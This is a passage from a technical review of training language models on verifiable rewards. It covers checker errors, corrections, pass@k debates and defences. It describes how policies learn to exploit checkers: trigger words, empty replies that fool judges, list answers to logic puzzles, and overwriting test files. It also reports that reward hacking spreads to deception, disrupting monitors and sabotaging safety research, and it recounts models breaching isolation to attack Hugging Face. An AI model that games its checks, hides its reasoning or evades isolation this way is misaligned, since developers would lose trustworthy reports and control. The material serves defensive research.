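The advantages suggest why. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but not its size, so with 10% of groups flipped, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. If all eight rollouts are correct, flipping the whole group still gives them identical rewards, so the weights don't change. Flipping only one reward gives that correct solution an advantage of −2.65. When each reward has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of all-correct groups contain at least one flip, so prompts the policy already solves reliably keep adding noise to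 the updates.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. *VerifyBench*, by Yan and colleagues (2026), roughly indicates how accurate a judge needs to be. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

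### Systematic errors that bring the policy no reward

A policy can learn to avoid false negatives that depend on an answer's format. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that rejected any correct answer containing a certain LaTeX bracket. The models first stopped using the bracket and then learned the arithmetic, ending close to the result obtained without this fault. Real checkers have many such faults at once. In the TinyV experiments, a policy trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when a second model corrected the false negatives.

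False positives can also be harmless if the policy doesn't learn to produce more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stricter tests, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.20 points. According to the paper, three unrelated models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training. The weak tests rewarded these mistakes, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

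Wrong answer keys can do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

### Why both claims can be right

"An imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive" sound like opposite conclusions, but the two papers studied different errors. Take a group of eight in which two rollouts are correct, three make the same common mistake and three give other wrong answers. The advantages depend on what the key contains:

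| Answer in the key | Two correct rollouts | Three with the common mistake | Three other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| A number no rollout gave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The common mistake | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

A random wrong answer key usually just wastes the group of rollouts, but a key containing the model's own mistake trains the model to make that mistake more often. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* states the general rule that a key affects training only if the model can produce rollouts that match it.

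It also matters whether an error repeats. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a prompt came up, so a prompt with a reversed reward on one pass usually had the right one on the next. A wrong answer key stays wrong on every pass, so its effects add up.

Zhu and Kang also argue that earlier studies overstated how well training tolerates wrong labels, because some of the labels those studies treated as wrong were correct. When Zhu and Kang checked labels built from model answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4% were correct, either because the original key was incomplete or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

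The destructive case seems more relevant to developers. Errors in real answer keys and tests recur every time, and models may well make the same mistakes as a key, particularly if a model wrote it. The evidence on both sides is narrow, though. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters.

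### Finding the error rate

Correcting for a checker's errors starts with knowing how often it errs, and the training logs don't contain this information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for false positives. If two tasks have the same checker but differ in which accepted responses are correct, training produces the same rewards, gradients and weights on both, so no analysis of those records can tell the tasks apart.

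To measure a checker's error rates, someone has to judge a sample of responses independently. If the sample has 200 accepted responses and 10% are wrong, the estimated percentage of wrong responses is accurate to within about four percentage points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

### Correcting the gradient

If p and n are known, a trainer can undo their average effect with a backward correction:

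corrected reward = (observed reward − p) / (1 − p − n)

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong responses (p = 0.05) and rejects 15% of correct ones (n = 0.15), the corrected reward is 1.19 for an accepted response and −0.06 for a rejected one. A correct response then earns an average of 0.85 × 1.19 − 0.15 × 0.06 ≈ 1, and a wrong one earns an average of 0. GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant shift or scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after that step, as does *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

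Dividing by J also increases the random variation in the rewards, tenfold when J is 0.1. Cai and colleagues propose a second method, the forward correction, which requires only the false-negative rate and remains stable under heavier noise. They estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model.

The gains are largest when the researchers add the errors themselves. With artificial, format-dependent false negatives, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates of reward models from a small set of labelled responses and gained up to 6.7 points on maths.

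Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai's team as effectively a change in the learning rate. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit by adjusting the learning rate directly. A single pair of error rates also can't identify which keys are wrong. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's labels even with the true error rates.

### Rechecking rejections

TinyV, the small model that rechecks answers a rule-based checker rejects, reduces the errors themselves. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested a similar combination of rules and a model. It added 2.3 points, slightly less than TinyV, and increased training time by 25.7%, compared with 6% for TinyV.

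Using a second model to recheck rejected answers is riskiest on hard prompts, where almost all rejections are right. Suppose the rules reject 15% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. The second model then rescues 80% of the wrongly rejected answers but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, rises from 0.85 to 0.92. But if the policy solves a prompt only 5% of the time, 1,000 rollouts contain 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The combined checker accepts about 48 of each, so about half the rewards go to wrong answers. The rules alone would give about 42 rewards, all for correct answers. Training can cope with the second model's mistakes if they are random, but if they follow a pattern, the policy has many chances to find it.

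### Repairing tests and labels

Only repairing the data worked for the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang studied. This can take a lot of work because someone has to recheck the answer keys. Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

When the checker is a set of tests, a developer can repair the worst sets first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task before training to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the reward given to wrong code. The repairs had little room to improve accuracy, since the weak tests had hardly affected it, but they made the training reward a better measure of progress.

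Rajan's audit included an automatic repair loop that ran each new test in a container before accepting it. The loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. Running the tests first is essential because many model-written tests rejected the reference patch. But this check can't catch a test that accepts the reference patch and rejects every other correct solution, so repairing inherited tests also requires running them against correct fixes that work differently from the reference patch.

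## How models learn to exploit a checker

GRPO reinforces any output the checker accepts, including incorrect ones. But an exploit spreads only if the policy sometimes produces it and the checker accepts it fairly reliably.

### Why training finds the gap

Suppose one rollout in 200 is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. About 4% of groups of eight then contain such an answer, which is two or three groups in a batch of 64. If the other seven rollouts in the group fail, only the exploit earns a reward, and its advantage is +2.65. If four of the seven solve the task, the exploit and each real solution get +0.77. Exploits therefore spread most easily on tasks that the policy can't yet solve. Random checker errors don't spread this way because they share no feature that the policy can learn to repeat.

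Moya and colleagues worked out when exploits crowd out correct answers. They assume exact gradients and a verifier that accepts every correct response. Let p be the share of responses the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. Then

rate of change of log( accepted wrong / correct ) = p(1 − p) × [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² ]

Here g, h and n are the directions in which the weights move to make correct responses, accepted wrong responses (exploits) and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The term with q is never negative and grows as exploits become more common, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation. The other term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. It can also be negative, and then learning the task makes exploits less common.

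In a simulation where 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning.

### Planting one error at a time

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact checker so that they could follow the true score throughout training. The task was the decimal sums described earlier, with three to six numbers each. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 questions per step. The table shows how many new questions the models then solved on the first attempt (pass@1):

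| What the checker wrongly accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%, so the "python" error left them far worse than they had started.

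The two words had such different effects because they came with different kinds of reply. With "python", the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of a normal solution, and the checker rewarded every such reply. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary worked solution, so the models kept their arithmetic but stopped improving. In the run that accepted approximate answers, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then had the same reward, and learning stalled.

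To predict the outcome, the researchers defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the replies that contain it. A positive value means that these replies are better than the rest of their group. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
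|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the checker wrongly rewarded "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. The model trained with "let me verify" didn't exploit the error and did about as well as with a perfect checker, probably because it became accurate before the phrase caught on. This can happen when the phrase is rare and tends to go with worse answers, since correct answers also earn the reward. Once the model is accurate, using the phrase brings almost no advantage. Each phrase had only one training run, so the results don't show exactly how common a harmful phrase must be to take over.

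The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how the models would turn out. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. When the checker accepted "python" replies only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the error. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it. The main pattern held in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

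### Judges that reward empty replies

Similar collapses happen with real judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's replies shrank to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution and then stopped, and the judge marked them correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became the same phrase.

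Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges ten replies with no content, such as punctuation marks and stock openings, for questions from five benchmarks. They also measured how well several of the judges agreed with people on ordinary replies, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance:

| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
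|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments match people's more closely than those of the 7-billion-parameter version, yet it accepts five times as many empty replies. The agreement test used only a model's genuine attempts at the problems. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

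Two obvious fixes had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the larger model's error rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because a judge that sees the question solves it and then approves its own answer. On open-ended questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to understand the reply.

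Whether a run collapses also depends on chance. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on MATH, five of ten runs collapsed, although only the random seed differed. Most of the collapsed runs ended in empty replies, which took over within about 170 steps. One training run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### A logic checker that accepts a list

Rule-based checkers can have the same problem. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, along with whether each train goes east or west, and has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker only tested whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so an answer that just listed the eastbound trains also passed.

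To find such answers, the researchers renamed every train and car and ran the check again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed only the original check:

| Model | Lists accepted as rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
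| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 |

Models gave most of the lists on hard puzzles. GPT-5 nano answered 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles with a list. Some lists were disguised with the syntax of a rule, so a reader skimming the answers could miss them.

Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, so the comparison between models doesn't prove that RLVR is the cause. The two OLMo models are better evidence, since version 3.1 differs mainly in having had more reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained OLMo-3-7B twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original check, the reward and the true score diverged around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With renamed objects in the check, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence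 that the incomplete check caused the exploit, at least for this model and kind of puzzle.

### The hidden-word experiments

Each of those training runs took 64 data-centre GPUs for about two days. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, which cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes for a run. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, to write short texts for 100 steps with the reward

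reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

The visible score came from requirements in the prompt, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained a certain word that the prompt never mentioned, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. The weight w set how much the hidden score counted.

One set of runs asked for a story about an ancient forest, without other requirements. The table shows how long each hidden word took to appear in half the stories:

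| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Each step had 128 rollouts, so "Tuesday" would at first have appeared about once every five steps, yet it reached 47.7% of stories by step 100. Above a starting share of about 1%, each doubling of that share shortened the process by three to five steps. The relationship is less certain for rarer words. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so the starting share for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

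Another set of runs kept the same prompts and changed how the visible score worked:

| Visible task | Visible score in training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
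| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard or too easy, because all the texts in a group then have nearly the same visible score and the word largely determines which gets the higher reward. If only one text contains it, standard GRPO gives that text an advantage of +2.65, however small w is, as with small format rewards. When visible scores vary more, the word may not be enough to raise a weak text above the group's mean. For example, if w is 0.1, four texts have a visible score of 0.9 and four have 0.6, and only one of the weaker texts contains the word, that text's reward is 0.64. The group's mean is 0.69, so training makes the text less likely.

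A fix can therefore backfire. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model exploited the hidden reward more. The ban made the visible task so hard that using "silver" became the easier way to gain reward. Telling the model in the prompt not to write about metals also made the exploit take over sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely.

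The experiments are useful evidence about how a rewarded side behaviour spreads, even though the hidden word was part of the reward and so arguably not an exploit. A checker's false positives are also part of the reward that training maximises, whatever the developer intended. The experiments can't show how often real checkers have such gaps, or whether a model would find an exploit that takes several steps.

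The hidden word was also unusually easy to exploit. A text could earn the bonus as well as a good visible score, whereas a false positive usually replaces a correct answer. That may be why Prime Intellect found no word rare enough to be safe, while "let me verify" disappeared in the arithmetic study. The 32-billion-parameter arithmetic run and the GPT-5 results show that exploitation isn't limited to small models, but the number of steps will differ, and Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each setting.

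### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit a checker may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to reward hack during production reinforcement learning, the kind of training Anthropic uses for its own models. These models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt the systems that monitored them, and sabotage safety research.

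Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could have thought the problem was solved.

Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model in its training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks, but it is following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and Rogero notes that later work found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it as one layer of protection among several.

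*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour, and both inoculation prompting and removing the loopholes from the environment reduced it. The researchers also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on synthetic documents meant to teach it a belief. Tests suggested the model had absorbed the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. Training on the documents also raised misalignment before any hacking began, mainly on a test of whether the model disrupts monitoring.

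### Open test environments and failures to reproduce hacking

Researchers who try to make a model exploit a verifier often find it hard. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a verifier that is vulnerable to it, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution really works. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many configurations. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Many apparent exploits were buggy attempts at a real solution that had passed weak tests.

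EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

In Countdown-Code, another open environment, the policy can overwrite the test program. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to hack it through reinforcement learning alone. They also trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen models are therefore not generally resistant, and a few bad examples in the training data may be enough to start the behaviour.

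A low hacking rate early in training can also be misleading. In an experiment with Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, the model's first attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed, and it returned to normal solutions. Later attempts succeeded, and by the end of training 99.9% of its answers were hacks and it solved only 1.2% of the problems. This pattern was most likely when the model could earn little reward from normal solutions.

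Prime Intellect has published its hidden-word environment too, and offered free computing time to people who wanted to test their own ideas about reward hacking.

### Defences

Developers can look for gaps in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software with many unusual inputs, to verifiers. A fuzzer can reveal, for example, that a code checker treats printed text as proof that a program works. Finding such flaws early avoids wasting a training run on a broken checker, but fuzzing covers only the kinds of input the fuzzer tries.

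Other defences have been measured on particular exploits:

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened graders for agents with tools | Exploit rate | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Judge retrained on replies that fooled it | False positives per training run | 655 | 42 |
| Logic check with renamed objects | Gap between reward and true score, out of 10 | 3.5 | near 0 |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted replies | Correct replies | 2.2% | 95.2% |
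| Lower advantage for suspicious rollouts | Hacking rate | 99.9% | 24.9% |

The tasks, models and measures differ, so the table doesn't show which defence is best.

**Withholding grading material.** A coding agent often works in the same container as the files that will grade it. The original R2E-Gym images left the tests readable, and the Multi-SWE images left the grading scripts readable. Prime Intellect hides such files until scoring but calls this "mitigation, not a guarantee", because policies in its own training runs exploited the remaining gaps, such as an editable test file. The company gives no figures for how much withholding helps. The drop from 6.5% to 0.8% in the table comes from a benchmark of tool-using agents. Task success stayed the same, so the stricter graders didn't seem to hinder legitimate solutions.

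**Grading in a separate sandbox.** As of July 2026, Prime Intellect planned to grade solutions in a sandbox that the agent can't reach. This should prevent an agent from changing the grader, but it can't fix weak tests or stop an agent from looking up a published answer. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a code editor company, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful solutions.

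Isolation must also hold against capable models. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued, but the models found another way to use the system. In July 2026 they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

To make a judge harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary judgements. It accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and matched GPT-4o in agreement with people. A judge trained only on the ordinary judgements accepted 1.1%, and the model both started from accepted 12.6%, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary judgements. Both judges' results come from tests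 outside reinforcement learning.

The judge in the table did go through that test. Retraining it on replies that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when the researchers searched for new weaknesses, they found replies that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy that trains for longer might also find them.

**Periodic trusted checks.** Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. That would be acceptable if the trigger were a harmless word, but not if it were tampering with a test file.

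Moya and colleagues used trusted checks more selectively. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of replies, but almost none were fully correct. The researchers then audited some of the accepted replies and used the results to push the weights away from the errors. Auditing every accepted reply raised correctness to 97.2%, only two points more than auditing a quarter of them. The audits were always right and the model had 0.5 billion parameters, so larger tasks may need more checking.

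**Monitoring.** Rewards alone can't reveal false positives, so a monitor needs other evidence. In the run with the Qwen judge, very short replies were a clear sign of them. In the hidden-word experiments, the visible score could fall as the word spread, and the frequency of other words changed too. Stories from a model trained to include "Tuesday" mentioned iron 20 percentage points more often.

Models can help read the rollouts, but they miss many hacks. Gupta and Joshi report that showing a detector ten coding attempts together raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, from 0.45 to 0.63. On hacks that change what a program does without obvious tampering, the score was at most 0.4. In the Phi-4-mini experiment, researchers looked for a pattern of activity inside the model associated with shortcuts and lowered the advantage of rollouts that showed it. This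 produced the last result in the table, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

Another option is to monitor the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes the plan to cheat. Rogero warns against making this monitoring part of the reward, since training can then teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

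## What training on verifiable rewards adds to a model

Even with a sound checker, a higher score after training can mean either that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or that it became more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers have debated which of these happens since early 2025. Most of the evidence comes from giving a model hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training.

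### One attempt and many

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a test with two problems. The base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are:

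| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) almost triples the model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem, but the base model scores higher by ten attempts. The base model should catch up with more attempts if RLVR only improves reliability, whereas new abilities should let the trained model solve problems that the base model misses even after hundreds of attempts.

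Pass@1 matters to someone who wants one answer, while a high pass@100 helps someone who can check the answers, for example by running tests on 100 candidate programs.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

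They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table gives its scores on other problems:

| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

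Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 barely fell, and pass@256 declined mostly after that.

The trained models also solved few new problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed on four that the starting model had solved.

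Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K. Of the 25 problems it had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to inflate pass@k in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. The small model could therefore learn to solve more problems when its training data contained solutions it would not have found itself.

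### How solid the crossover is

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether such crossovers could be due to chance. A model's scores for different numbers of attempts, such as 100 and 101, come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang examined nine public models at the usual token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result did not hold after a correction for testing many models.

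Token limits can also hide a crossover or create one. With 8,000 tokens per response, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and there was no crossover. With 32,000 tokens, a clear crossover appeared on the same problems.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with the longer limit:

| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
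|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The crossover is statistically clear for the two small models, but absent or unsupported for the two larger ones. ProRL solved 11 problems that its base model had missed in 128 attempts, but failed to solve 33 that the base model had solved.

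Training affects equally difficult problems very differently. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems the models could no longer solve after training, they usually settled on a single wrong answer. When Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

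This fits the account in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), in which RLVR helps when a model's most common answer is correct and can do harm when the correct answer is rare. Until a rare correct answer appears in a group, updates on other problems can make it even rarer.

The losses over many attempts are small next to the gains on a single attempt. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four GRPO settings and tested it on 3,000 new problems. One setting gained 23 points with one attempt per problem. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems after 4,096, though the crossover was statistically clear for only one. A version trained to imitate reference solutions gained less with one attempt but was 24 problems ahead after 4,096.

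### Longer training and stricter scoring

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models hadn't trained for long enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports an argument by ProRL's developers that most runs stop after a few hundred steps, before the model has had time to explore. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) continued for thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) credits it with showing that performance can keep improving over that span. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some hard programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaued on others.

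Yang's results don't contradict this, because they come from competition mathematics. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) mentions the view that base models keep up with RL-trained models only in fields they were already well trained in, though it concludes that the current recipe mostly preserves what the base model can solve. More training steps alone are unlikely to help, since they lowered pass@256 in the Omni-MATH run. The later project *BroRL* (2025) increases the number of rollouts per prompt instead. When Yue and colleagues raised that number from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually scored higher.

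*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Its own measure counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, RLVR helped at every number of attempts. The objection is somewhat persuasive for math problems with short numerical answers, which a model can guess correctly in hundreds of tries. But it can't easily explain the 24 valid solutions among 25 in GSM8K. The new measure also depends on how reliably a person or model can judge the reasoning.

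### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@256 is an average over problems, so it can stay the same or fall even when a model learns to solve new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number later stopped being solvable, so the average fell.

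The model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems before training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. With eight rollouts per problem, even one success suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and then pass@256 is

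1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 0.0000000000000014

Further updates on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but they narrow the policy to fewer kinds of solution. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes through the data, average pass@1 on two of the harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so training made the observed mistakes less likely and everything else more likely. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's.

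Their full method gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while plain REINFORCE lowered it to 68.7%. However, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 reduces pass@k. If so, developers can still choose how much pass@k to give up, and the simplest way to give up less is to stop training early.

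### Tasks the base model never solves

The clearest test of new ability would be a task that the base model always fails, so no rollout earns a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure before the model can learn from rewards. A curriculum that starts with easier versions of the task is one way to provide that structure.

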